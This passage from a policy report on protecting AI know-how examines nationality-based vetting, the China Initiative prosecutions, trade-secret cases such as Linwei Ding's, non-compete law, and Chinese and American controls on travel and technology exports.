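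Both governments use nationality to decide whom to check, but the American rule also makes a person's past institution grounds for refusal. These criteria are quick to apply but crude. In the earlier example of a company with 10,000 staff and 5 hostile insiders, suppose that 2,000 of the staff, including 4 of the insiders, come from one country. A person from that country is then 16 times as likely to be hostile as a colleague from elsewhere, but excluding all 2,000 would remove 1,996 loyal people and still leave one insider. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the true ones, but nationality would have to be a far stronger signal than this to identify a spy.

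The British approach should exclude fewer harmless people because officials see the research plan. But the plan is the applicant's own description, and a project can change after the certificate arrives. It is also hard to predict which AI methods will have military uses. There are no public figures on how many leaks either policy has prevented.

### The China Initiative in court

The China Initiative relied on prosecutions rather than visas. The US Justice Department started it in November 2018 to fight economic espionage and other threats from the Chinese state, and it soon extended to academics. Law360's *'Overheated'* reports that prosecutors indicted nearly two dozen academics, mostly over errors in government paperwork or alleged false statements to investigators rather than over spying. It found more dismissals than convictions. Documents from some cases also showed that people in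 the FBI had doubted whether the prosecutions were wise.

In July 2021 the department dropped five cases against Chinese researchers within two days, after dismissing another case earlier that month. In September a judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineering professor in Tennessee whom prosecutors had accused of hiding a post in China when he obtained NASA funding. Los Angeles Times' *Why Trump's anti-spy 'China Initiative' is unraveling* (2021) counts all seven cases among the initiative's failures. In January 2022 prosecutors also dropped the charges against Gang Chen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and admitted they could no longer prove their case, according to Dechert's *Department of Justice "China Initiative" Dead in Name, Alive in Substance* (2022).

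A jury convicted the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber of making false statements to federal officials and filing false tax returns, and the NASA scientist Meyya Meyyappan pleaded guilty to making false statements. Neither conviction was for passing secrets to China.

Even when an accusation failed, it could seriously harm the accused, and the extent of the harm depended partly on the employer. Axios' *DOJ's China Initiative under scrutiny as cases fall apart* (2022) reports that MIT paid Chen's legal costs and that more than 170 of its professors signed a letter supporting him. The University of Tennessee fired Hu after his arrest and rehired him only after the court cleared him.

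Broader studies of economic espionage cases found a similar pattern. Guo (2021), in *US unfairly targeting Chinese over industrial spying, says report*, describes research published by the Committee of 100, a group of prominent Chinese Americans. The research found that prosecutors used the Economic Espionage Act against people of Chinese descent at a higher rate than against other defendants, but won convictions in a clearly smaller share of those cases. More spying could explain the higher rate of charges, but it does not as easily explain the lower conviction rate, which suggests that prosecutors brought cases on weaker evidence.

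But bias is not the only possible reason. *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”*, a law review article that also found significant differences for Asian defendants, notes that a person who escapes conviction may still be guilty. Its data were too limited to rule out a real increase in espionage by Chinese Americans after 2009. Cases involving a foreign government may also be harder to prove in open court.

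The Justice Department ended the initiative in February 2022, though existing cases continued. Matthew Olsen, the head of its National Security Division, said genuine security concerns had driven the prosecutions, but in *Countering Nation-State Threats* (Olsen, 2022) he accepted that putting the cases under one label had created a harmful impression that the department treated people with ties to China differently. From then on, his division would supervise academic cases itself and weigh the evidence of intent and the connection to national security. Researchers who voluntarily corrected their paperwork would be less likely to face prosecution.

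### Effects on scientists

For *Caught in the Crossfire*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent in tenured or tenure-track jobs at American universities. According to a summary from Stanford SCCEI, a research centre on China's economy, 61% had considered leaving the United States and 45% were avoiding federal grant applications. Scientists who felt threatened may have been more likely to answer, and, as with the Russian scientists whom Ball and Gerber questioned, considering leaving is very different from leaving.

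The study therefore also tracked actual moves, using the institutions listed on more than 2.3 million papers. Departures of China-born scientists rose by 75% after 2018, and two-thirds of those who left went to China. Most China-born scientists still intended to stay. The number leaving had been growing for some time, so the initiative can't account for the whole increase. Better jobs in China and the pandemic may also have contributed. But if fear of investigation caused part of the increase, a policy meant to keep knowledge out of China led some scientists to take their knowledge there.

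Two other studies used comparison groups. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) examined a separate campaign by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for much of American medical research. In August 2018 the NIH director asked universities to investigate undisclosed foreign funding. By July 2021 the investigations had involved at least 214 scientists, and 90% of the cases concerned money or activities in China. Some of the scientists lost grants or jobs.

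Jia and colleagues compared 35,140 life scientists who had written papers with colleagues in China with 78,086 who had worked only with colleagues in other foreign countries. After 2018, the first group's output of biomedical papers fell by 2.1% relative to the second group's, and citations of those papers fell by about 10%. Some of the 12 scientists the team interviewed said they had become reluctant to start projects with people in China and had changed subjects, which set them back somewhat. China's strict pandemic rules could have had a similar effect, although the decline began in 2019, before the pandemic.

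*Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to other sciences, including computing. The study matched 6,926 US-based scientists who had often worked with Chinese colleagues to 13,685 similar scientists who had worked with colleagues from other countries. After 2018, the first group received 17.5% less federal funding a year. By the end of 2021, 92% of them were still publishing, compared with 95% of the second group. The losses were concentrated in fields where the United States and China compete, such as engineering and computing.

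Many scientists responded by moving to a new subject. This reduced the loss of funding on average, but it didn't help scientists of Asian descent, people early in their careers or those in the most sensitive fields. The figures don't distinguish scientists who stopped applying for grants from those whose applications were rejected. Someone who left a university for an AI company and stopped publishing would also count as lost to science, even if they were doing more advanced work than before.

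All three studies measure the downsides of scrutiny, but none measures how many secrets it protected. They mainly cover university scientists, whose results would usually have been published anyway. A researcher at an AI company may know things the company never intends to publish, so a leak could do more harm and stricter checks might be more worthwhile.

### The case for stricter rules

People who favour such rules argue that China's government runs a large, organised effort to obtain foreign technology. Tromblay (2025), in *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats*, considers insiders the most damaging part of this effort. He points to recruitment schemes such as Thousand Talents, which offer posts and money to experts working abroad. CSIS's *Survey of Suspected Chinese Linked Espionage in the United States since 2000* (2022) lists 152 incidents up to 2020, about three-quarters of them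 after 2009. CSIS warns that part of the increase may come from greater press attention and a US government more willing to name China. The list also includes hacking by outsiders, which staff vetting would not have prevented.

Ties to a country can matter even when a person is completely loyal, because the state can threaten their relatives. In one case Olsen described, people working for China's government harassed a man's daughter and brought his elderly father to the United States to warn him that his family would suffer unless he returned to China. He was targeted in a campaign to force people back to China and was not a researcher with secrets, but the same methods could work on an AI engineer. This is a good reason to ask about family abroad and to offer help to people who come under pressure, but a weaker reason to exclude them, since they are the victims.

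Supporters can also argue that AI secrets justify more false alarms than most other secrets do. Andrew Grotto, a former White House cybersecurity official, told Axios that stolen AI code can be put to use quickly, whereas someone who steals a chip design still has to build the hardware. If one leak would cost a company far more than 500 follow-up interviews, holding the interviews may be sensible. That argument doesn't extend to dismissing 500 people, because the company would lose more staff that way than it would from most leaks.

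The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, takes the opposite view, arguing that most of the cases have no connection to national security and that officials should justify their worries with systematic evidence. One of the serious exceptions it mentions is the case of John Reece Roth, a University of Tennessee professor who exported data on technology for military drones. Roth was born in the United States, so a rule based on nationality would have missed him.

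Harsh rules can also weaken the other checks. Olsen said distrust of the Justice Department could harm security by alienating the communities that China's government targets. An engineer who expects to be treated as a suspect is less likely to report a strange job offer or a threat to a parent, and the company may have no other way to learn of either before files go missing.

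## Trade-secret law and job restrictions for people who leave

An employer can vet and monitor people only while they work for it. After they leave, it has to rely on trade-secret law and the terms of their contracts.

### Skill, secrets and memory

A specialist who changes jobs in the United States may take her general skill with her, even if she acquired it at her old employer's expense, but not the employer's trade secrets. Federal law treats information as a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it and can't easily work it out by lawful means. For example, knowing how to diagnose an unstable training run is general skill, but the settings that one company found after a hundred failed runs may be a trade secret, and so may the knowledge of which settings failed. Much AI know-how falls between the two,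 and nobody can be sure how a court would classify it.

An employer that sues must identify the secret, show that it meets the legal definition, and prove that someone improperly acquired, disclosed or used it. The parties nearly always fight over whether the material was a trade secret, according to the law firm Orrick's *In a Blockbuster Economic Espionage Act Prosecution* (2019). Prosecutors can avoid that fight by charging attempt or conspiracy, because neither charge requires proof that the information was a trade secret. A competitor that works out the same idea independently, or learns it from a published paper, does not violate trade-secret law.

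The law can also protect a secret that someone carries only in memory. In 1999 the Supreme Court of Washington State held that customer information counted as a trade secret even when former employees had memorised it. But misuse of a memorised secret is much harder to prove than misuse of a copied file. Copying usually leaves a log entry, and the file shows what the person took. If a researcher remembers a training method and her new employer adopts something similar three months later, her old employer has to show that the idea came from her and not from the new employer's own experiments. The new employer holds most of the evidence, and the researcher may not remember where she learned what.

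Some American courts will keep a person out of a job in which she would inevitably use her old employer's secrets. California's courts reject this approach. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets a judge put conditions on a new job only if there is evidence of threatened misuse, not merely because of what the person knows.

### The Linwei Ding case

The best-documented theft of AI know-how involved copied files. Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to write software that helps graphics processors run AI workloads efficiently, so he had legitimate access to much of what he took. According to the Justice Department's *Indictment* (2024), he copied text from Google's files into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. Prosecutors said this helped him avoid detection by Google's software for monitoring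 data transfers.

The indictment dates Ding's first upload to 21 May 2022, about three weeks before the emails about a job at a Chinese start-up. Axios dated the start of the thefts to 2021, after the start-up had offered him the job. The offer was worth about $14,800 a month plus a bonus and shares. By the end of May 2023 Ding had also founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, which planned to build software for managing large AI computing systems. He did not tell Google about either company.

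The files described the hardware and software of the data centres in which Google trains its models, including its own AI chips, its GPU systems and the program that assigns work to thousands of chips. The government counted more than 500 files in the first indictment and more than 1,000 in the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National In Relation To Alleged Plan* in February 2025. By mid-2026 its total was 1,255 documents with an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The trade secrets took up a little over 2,000 of those pages.

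Google did not notice these uploads for 19 months. On 2 December 2023 Ding sent more files to a second personal account, which Google detected. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work and had no plans to leave, and on 8 December he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Within days he had booked a one-way flight to Beijing. Google's logs had recorded the earlier uploads, but the company searched them only around 29 December, after learning that Ding had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of Zhisuan. Footage from building cameras showed that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge while Ding was in China, so that he appeared to be at the office.

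Google's precautions did not stop Ding, but they helped the case against him. The indictment lists guards, restricted access, transfer logs, staff training and a confidentiality agreement, which all bear on whether Google took reasonable measures to protect its secrets. Ding's lawyers argued that the documents did not meet the legal definition of a trade secret. They also argued that prosecutors were turning Google's workplace rules into criminal law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026).

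On 29 January 2026, after an 11-day trial, the jury found Ding guilty on all 14 counts. It deliberated for three hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). For each of seven categories of trade secret, Ding was convicted of one count of theft and one of economic espionage. Economic espionage also requires proof that the thief intended or knew that a foreign government would benefit. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* called the verdict the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI. It cited Ding's application to a Shanghai talent programme, in which he wrote that he would help China reach an international level of computing infrastructure.

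Judge Vince Chhabria overturned Ding's seven espionage convictions on 20 August but upheld the seven for theft, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He overturned the espionage convictions mainly because prosecutors had told the jury that Ding stole the secrets between May 2022 and April 2023, but their evidence that he wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came from the following autumn. Ding had downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, when his plans were clearer, but the judge did not think prosecutors had presented that download to the jury as a theft. *AI Security Priorities*, written in July, is therefore out of date in describing Ding as convicted of stealing for China's benefit.

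Prosecutors asked for nearly six years in prison (Atkins, 2026, *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*), while the defence asked for three months of home confinement. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months minus one day, followed by two years of supervised release. He also ordered Ding to pay more than $189,000 in restitution (NDTV Profit, *Who Is Linwei Ding?*) and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The standard sentencing range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for what Ding had done. That range depends heavily on financial loss, so the court probably did not accept that Google had suffered a large loss.

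The judge's descriptions of the crime are hard to reconcile. In August he found the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. At the sentencing he called it a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Another engineer, Chenguang Gong, received nearly four years in prison for stealing sensor technology. The Justice Department stressed that Gong had promoted the converters he wanted to develop in China as useful for radar and missile guidance. The military use may explain part of the difference between the two sentences, but two cases before different judges are too few to show a pattern.

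The Justice Department has appealed to have the espionage convictions restored, and Ding has appealed his remaining convictions, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the start-up programme MiraclePlus and three companies linked to it. China's commerce ministry promised "necessary measures" in response, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

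MiraclePlus denies having invested in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. In the 2024 indictment, prosecutors alleged that Ding had signed an agreement giving a MiraclePlus affiliate 7% of Zhisuan in return for capital. The denial and the allegation could both be true if the affiliate never provided the capital.

Ding was unusually easy to convict. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former defence official who tracks such cases, told The Wire China that Ding had gone on a "marketing spree" to advertise the technology he allegedly stole. Even so, the verdict came two years after Google discovered the uploads. A conviction may deter others, but it comes too late to protect the secret, because a lead in AI usually lasts only months and a competitor might have caught up several times while the case was in court.

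### Civil suits between AI companies

Civil courts can act faster, because a judge can issue a temporary order within days. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI alleged that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models, tried to hide the copying, and admitted some of this in a meeting. In early September Judge Rita Lin temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI. The order was meant to preserve the situation while the case continued, and was not a finding that Li had stolen anything.

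In September 2025 xAI also sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had recruited xAI's staff to obtain source code and information about data centres. OpenAI denied this and called the suit harassment. Lin dismissed the complaint in February 2026 but allowed xAI to revise it. She found that xAI had alleged misconduct by former employees but not by OpenAI. Hiring people from a competitor is legal, so xAI needed to allege facts suggesting that OpenAI had encouraged them to take secrets or had used what they brought. The ruling did not decide whether any of xAI's secrets had reached OpenAI.

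Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, made a similar claim against its competitor Mercor in September 2025. Scale alleged that a former employee had taken more than 100 confidential documents, many about customers. One of Mercor's founders replied that the former employee had old documents in a personal online drive, but that Mercor had never opened them.

All three suits depend heavily on allegedly copied files, as the Ding case did. This is probably because companies seldom sue over remembered ideas, since they can't prove their claims, in which case court records understate the kind of leak that worried RAND's experts most. A less likely explanation is that people who leave AI companies usually copy files when they take secrets.

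### What contracts can restrict

Contracts let an employer restrict someone without proving that she took a secret.

| Term | What it restricts | Does it protect a remembered idea? | Effect on someone leaving military work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality agreement | Using or revealing the employer's secrets | Yes, but a breach is hard to prove | May stop her from describing her experience to a civilian employer |
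| Non-compete clause | Joining or founding a competitor for a set time | It delays the idea's use | Can block a civilian job, often without pay |
| Garden leave | Working elsewhere during a paid period after resignation | It delays the idea's use | Delays the new job, but she has an income |
| Non-disparagement agreement | Criticising the employer | No | May stop her from explaining why she left |

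California has refused to enforce nearly all employee non-competes since 1872. Since January 2024 its law has also applied to agreements signed in other states, and employers may not include such a clause in a contract. Most of the leading American AI companies are based in California, so their staff there can leave and immediately join a competitor. They still have to keep trade secrets, and their employer can forbid outside work while it employs them, as Google's contract with Ding did, though he ignored the ban.

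Most other American states enforce non-competes that they consider reasonable. In April 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued a rule that would have banned nearly all of them nationwide. It estimated that about 30 million people, one in five American workers, had such a clause. A federal judge in Texas struck down the rule in August 2024, before it took effect, ruling that the FTC lacked the power to issue it. The FTC dropped its appeal in September 2025 and now challenges individual employers.

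British courts enforce a non-compete if it goes no further than necessary to protect a legitimate business interest. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had used six-month non-competes for some staff in London and non-competes of up to a year for some senior researchers, who remained on full pay. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote that people from DeepMind contacted him every week in despair about how to escape. Google said it used the clauses selectively and that its contracts were in line with the market. In November 2025, the British government asked for views on limiting or banning non-competes.

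A rough calculation suggests how long such a clause needs to last. Suppose a researcher knows methods that put her employer four months ahead of a competitor. If better methods reduce the computing power needed for the same result by a factor of 6 a year, her knowledge would cut the competitor's needs by a factor of 1.8 on the day she left. After two months the factor would be about 1.3, because the competitor would have made progress, and after four months the advantage would be gone. A six-month clause would outlast this lead, and the second half of a year-long clause would mainly keep her skill away from competitors. Some ideas stay secret for much longer than four months, but an employer that wants a full year should be able to name such an idea.

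Employers are more selective about imposing non-competes when they pay people during the restricted period. Keeping someone who earns $500,000 a year idle for six months costs $250,000 at full salary, so a company is unlikely to do this with everyone who leaves. An unpaid non-compete costs almost nothing, so the employer has less reason to limit it to people who know valuable secrets.

Non-disparagement agreements don't protect technical knowledge, and they make it harder for outsiders to learn why people leave. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned over safety concerns, refused to sign, though he believed he was giving up most of his family's wealth. After the report, OpenAI dropped the condition and released most former staff from the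 promise. A Californian law in force since January 2026 protects certain employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks, but it would not normally cover objections to a lawful military contract.

### What happened when states changed their laws

People who sign non-competes may differ from those who don't, so the most useful studies look at changes in state law. Michigan had banned non-competes since 1905 but repealed the ban, apparently by accident, when it rewrote its competition law in 1985. Employers and workers had therefore not expected the change, and it was probably not a response to conditions in the labour market.

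Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming used this accident in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009). They tracked inventors through the employers named on their patents and compared the change in Michigan with the change in states that still did not enforce non-competes. Michigan inventors became about 8% less likely to change employers, relative to inventors in those states. The effect was roughly twice as large for inventors who specialised in a narrow technical field. The researchers still found an effect after allowing for changes in the car industry, on which Michigan's economy depended.

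In a later paper, *Regional disadvantage?* (2015), Marx, Jasjit Singh and Fleming found that the new law also led inventors to leave Michigan for states that did not enforce non-competes. The effect was strongest for inventors who had the most-cited patents and worked with more colleagues. A state that enforces non-competes to keep knowledge in local companies may therefore lose some of its best inventors to other states.

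Hawaii banned non-compete agreements for technology workers in 2015. Natarajan Balasubramanian and colleagues, in *Locked In?* (2022), found that these workers' mobility rose by 11% and the pay of new hires by 4%. Workers can bargain for higher pay when they can threaten to leave. But Hawaii's technology industry is small, and software workers there have fewer possible employers than those in California, so the effect might be larger elsewhere.

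Employers argue that they invest more in people who can't immediately take the results to a competitor, and there is some evidence for this. Evan Starr, in *Consider This* (2019), estimated that workers received 14% more training in states with average enforcement than they would without any. But stricter enforcement also seems to reduce innovation. Matthew Johnson, Michael Lipsitz and Alison Pei studied many changes in state law and found that a typical move towards stricter enforcement reduced patenting by 16% to 19% over the following ten years.

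None of these studies measured leaks, and job changes are an imperfect measure of them, because people can move without revealing anything or talk too much at a conference without changing jobs. If the Michigan figure applied to AI, about 92 of every 100 moves would still happen, so enforceable non-competes would slow the spread of know-how only a little. The true effect could be larger, because DeepMind can enforce its clauses more carefully than an average Michigan employer did in the 1980s, or smaller, because AI researchers have enough offers to refuse such terms or move to California. Findings about inventors who file patents also may not fully apply to people whose employers never publish their most valuable ideas.

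### How the same clause can block a civilian job

A non-compete restricts moves to competitors, whether the work is military or civilian. Suppose an engineer at a military drone company wants to join a crop-photography business. Both companies train models to recognise objects in aerial images, so her employer could argue that they compete. If she wanted to join an army laboratory instead, the clause might not apply, because the laboratory sells nothing. The clause could therefore stop her from leaving military work without stopping a civilian colleague from starting it. Separate laws restrict what some former military staff may do, but most engineers at private companies have never served.

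In October 2025, Palantir, which supplies software to both armed forces and businesses, sued former engineers who had joined Percepta, a start-up that builds AI tools for companies. Palantir alleged that they had broken their non-compete agreements and that one had sent herself confidential documents. The engineers denied wrongdoing. The suit was about commercial competition, and Palantir would have had the same complaint if the engineers had joined another military supplier.

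These clauses also affect people who object to their employer's military contracts. A DeepMind researcher in London who resigns in protest may have to wait months before joining another AI company, whereas a colleague in California can start at once. If DeepMind pays her while she waits, she loses experience but little money. If it doesn't, she may decide to stay. To move such people into civilian work, a programme would then have to cover a year's salary before they started.

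An employer could reduce the conflict by naming specific competitors in the non-compete clause, keeping the restriction short and paying the person while it lasts. It could also waive the clause for civilian jobs that wouldn't use its secrets. But companies write these terms to protect their business and have little reason to make it easier to leave military work. A government that wanted more people to leave could require its military suppliers to grant such a waiver, though those suppliers would then lose staff more easily.

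## State controls on travel and on sharing knowledge

An employer can delay a specialist's next job, but only a state can stop her from travelling or imprison her for training a foreign army. States use three main controls on people with sensitive knowledge.

| Control | What triggers it | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to leave the country | A trip by someone the state considers important, or a decision that a particular person is a risk | China's rules for AI staff | Calls, files and conversations with foreign visitors |
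| Licence to share technology | Showing or explaining controlled technology to a foreigner, even at home | American deemed-export rules | Published work, and technology that is not on the control list |
| Licence to work for a foreign military | Accepting such work after a defence job | Australia's 2024 law | Most work for foreign civilian employers |

An AI engineer in Hangzhou may therefore need permission to go on holiday, even if she never discusses her work while she is away. An engineer in California can travel without permission but may need a licence to explain a controlled machine to a Chinese colleague in the same office.

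### China's travel controls

China has long restricted foreign travel by nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state companies. It extended similar controls to private AI companies over about 18 months.

| Date | Measure | People affected | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Advice to avoid the United States | Leading AI founders and researchers | Press reports, no published rule |
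| Reported May 2026 | Official approval before foreign travel | Selected founders, researchers and executives at private companies | Unnamed sources |
| 15 September 2026 | Exit bans for violating technology-export rules | Any Chinese citizen | Published regulation |
| Reported 28 September 2026 | Official approval before foreign travel | Spouses and children of some AI and chip executives | Unnamed sources |

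The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission before leaving* links the 2025 advice to fears of data leaks, technology theft and foreign recruitment. Some engineers at private companies also had to report their travel plans but did not always need approval.

In 2026, China began requiring some people at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before travelling, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. The requirement applied to anyone officials judged important enough to the country, whatever their seniority. The report doesn't establish how many people this covers. Neither company commented, and the industry ministry did not respond.

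In September, Bloomberg reported that some relatives needed approval too, even for short trips. According to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026), officials had already notified several people and planned to add more. Both reports come from the same news agency and rely on unnamed sources, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

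A similar scheme in another industry makes reports of these controls more credible. Asia Times (2026) describes trial restrictions that began after senior staff left state-owned producers of rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. Former staff could not work for similar foreign companies for three years, and relatives of key employees had to apply well before they travelled. The authorities also put digital watermarks in internal documents, which raised an alert if a copy turned up abroad.

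### What the exit rules allow

Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) gives the Chinese text of the exit rules beside an edited machine translation. Article 4 contains three grounds for barring a Chinese citizen from leaving the country. Two of them, document or border offences and crimes abroad that harm national security, carry bans of six months to three years.

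China's commerce ministry and other national departments may bar people from leaving the country if they violate export-control, technology-trade "or other regulations" in a way that may endanger the security of China's industry or technology. This is the ground for exit bans that matters for AI specialists, and it has no time limit. Officials said they were responding partly to people who left the country in breach of the rules and then illegally transferred technology, according to *中國出入境新規9月15日實施 涉管制技術者難出國門*, a report on the Taiwanese news site UDN.

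Lawyers disagree about how far this goes. Song and Guan (2026), of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, think the state must find a violation and can't bar someone merely because of her occupation or employer. CISTEC's *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026), a note by a Japanese organisation that advises companies on export controls, says Article 4 clearly allows the state to bar people who may threaten national security, even if they have not violated a specific law. The wording supports Song and Guan's reading, because it requires the danger to come from a violation. But the phrase "other regulations" could cover a great deal, and an exit law in force since 2013 already lets national departments bar people who may endanger national security.

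Under Article 6, the authorities must tell the person in writing why they have imposed the ban and how to challenge it, unless doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation. An engineer whose case fell under that exception might first learn of the ban at the border, without the reasons she would need to appeal it.

Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that outsiders will know how China applies its broad powers only once there are cases (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026). The effect of China's rules also depends on which technologies it controls. Its list has included some AI methods, such as personalised recommendation, since 2020. A company may violate the controls even if no one sends a file. Song and Guan advise companies to check whether remote access or a conversation could count as a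 transfer, and to review cases in which staff join a competitor abroad.

The exit rules don't explain the reported approval requirement for AI staff and their families. Song and Guan find no new general system of exit approval in the rules, and the Business Times report treats the rules and the requirement as separate measures. The requirement probably rests on unpublished instructions, so it is hard to check whether officials are applying it correctly.

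### Manus

Months before the new rules took effect, China had barred two AI founders from leaving the country. Their company, Manus, makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little human help. Xiao Hong founded Manus's original company in Beijing in 2022. After the agent became popular in 2025, Manus moved its headquarters and most of its Chinese staff to Singapore. In December 2025, Meta, the American owner of Facebook, announced that it was buying Manus, for about $2 billion according to most reports.

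China's commerce ministry announced a review in January 2026. In March the state planning agency called Xiao and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing, questioned them about foreign investment rules and told them they could not leave the country. The Straits Times' *Beijing restricts Singapore-based Manus founders from leaving China* attributes this account to three unnamed people who spoke to the *Financial Times*. Neither man had been charged with a crime. The case therefore contradicts observers quoted by Asia Times, who thought that before the new rules China could stop people from leaving only during a criminal investigation.

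On 27 April the planning agency prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to reverse it. Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) gives the decision in one sentence, which refers to laws and regulations but does not explain the security risk. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) describes the decision as probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign purchase in China's AI sector under review rules from 2021. China claimed authority because the original Beijing company still existed, according to Mint's *Meta preparing to unwind $2.5 billion Manus acquisition, let co-founders go*.

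By then Meta had connected Manus to its own systems, and Manus staff had moved into Meta's Singapore offices. The reversal reportedly required Meta to remove any data or technology it had received. Meta could delete files, but its engineers would still remember what they had learned from Manus staff over several months. Holding two founders in Beijing did little to prevent that exchange, though it probably gave China leverage over the deal.

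Manus resumed independent operations on 1 September, according to Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*. Chinese investors, including Tencent, bought the business back from Meta. On 8 October, Manus's parent company announced more than $500 million in new funding, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), whose headline gives the sum in Singapore dollars.

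An unnamed source told a Singaporean newspaper that China had lifted the restrictions on both founders. Lianhe Zaobao's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* (2026) adds that Xiao was in Singapore on 28 September, so his ban lasted less than seven months. The new investment valued the company at $4 billion, about twice what Meta reportedly paid.

The outcome makes a move to Singapore less useful to founders who hope to sell to an American buyer. *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA*, an August report by the Portuguese public broadcaster RTP, cites the *Financial Times* as saying that China was also considering export controls on AI agent technology. Under such controls, Article 4 could apply to many more engineers. But China's claim depended on the Beijing company, so a founder could also conclude that it is safer to start abroad and never set up a company in China.

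### When teaching a colleague counts as an export

The United States rarely restricts its citizens' travel as a way to protect technology. Its export rules instead restrict what people may share, including with foreigners inside the country. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. A release can be a document, a conversation or a look at equipment that reveals how it works.

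Suppose a company in Texas wants a Chinese engineer on a work visa to help design a chip-making machine. The company has to check whether the design is on the Commerce Department's control list and whether sending it to China would require a licence. If so, it needs a licence before she sees the design, even if she never leaves Texas. It might not need one for a Canadian colleague. If the Chinese engineer becomes a permanent resident of the United States, the requirement ends for her, because the deemed-export rule no longer treats her as foreign.

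To protect open science, the rules exempt published technology and the results of fundamental research, meaning research that scientists ordinarily publish and have not agreed to keep secret for commercial or national security reasons. The exemption for fundamental research follows a policy that President Ronald Reagan set in 1985. A company that funds a university project may check a paper for its own confidential data, but the project loses the exemption if the company can forbid publication.

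A university team that intends to publish a new way to train AI models can therefore include students from any country. A company that keeps the same method secret can't rely on the research exemption, but it usually doesn't need to, because most general AI methods are not on the control list. So deemed-export rules do little to protect the algorithmic insights that RAND's experts were worried about.

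Adding those insights to the list would be difficult because officials would have to describe a secret technique precisely enough for companies to recognise it, and the description could give part of it away. A broader category, such as methods for training large models, would avoid this problem, but AI companies would then need licences for many of their foreign staff. Some might hire fewer foreigners or exclude them from the most advanced work, including people no government suspects of anything.

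### The short-lived control on model weights

Model weights are easier to put on an export control list because they are a file. The Biden administration listed them in January 2025 in its "diffusion rule", which mainly governed exports of advanced chips. The rule covered the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, a hundred times the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. Companies would have needed a licence to send such weights to most countries, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and some close allies. Weights that a developer had published were exempt.

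Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. No company had to obtain a licence for weights under the rule, and no later rule appears to have restored the control.

Such a control could have stopped a company from putting its best model in a poorly guarded foreign data centre. It would have done less to prevent theft, because thieves would ignore the licensing requirement, and it would not have affected distillation.

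### Former defence staff who work for foreign militaries

In October 2022 the British government warned that China had recruited up to 30 former British military pilots to train its armed forces. Recruiters had reportedly offered them about £240,000 a year. China wanted to learn how Western air forces fly and fight, so the pilots didn't need to take any documents. Australia reviewed its own rules after reports that recruiters had also approached Australian pilots.

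Australian police had arrested Daniel Duggan, a former US Marine pilot and naturalised Australian, the same month at the request of the United States. American prosecutors accuse him of training Chinese military pilots in South Africa about a decade earlier without the licence that American arms-export law requires. He denies the charges.

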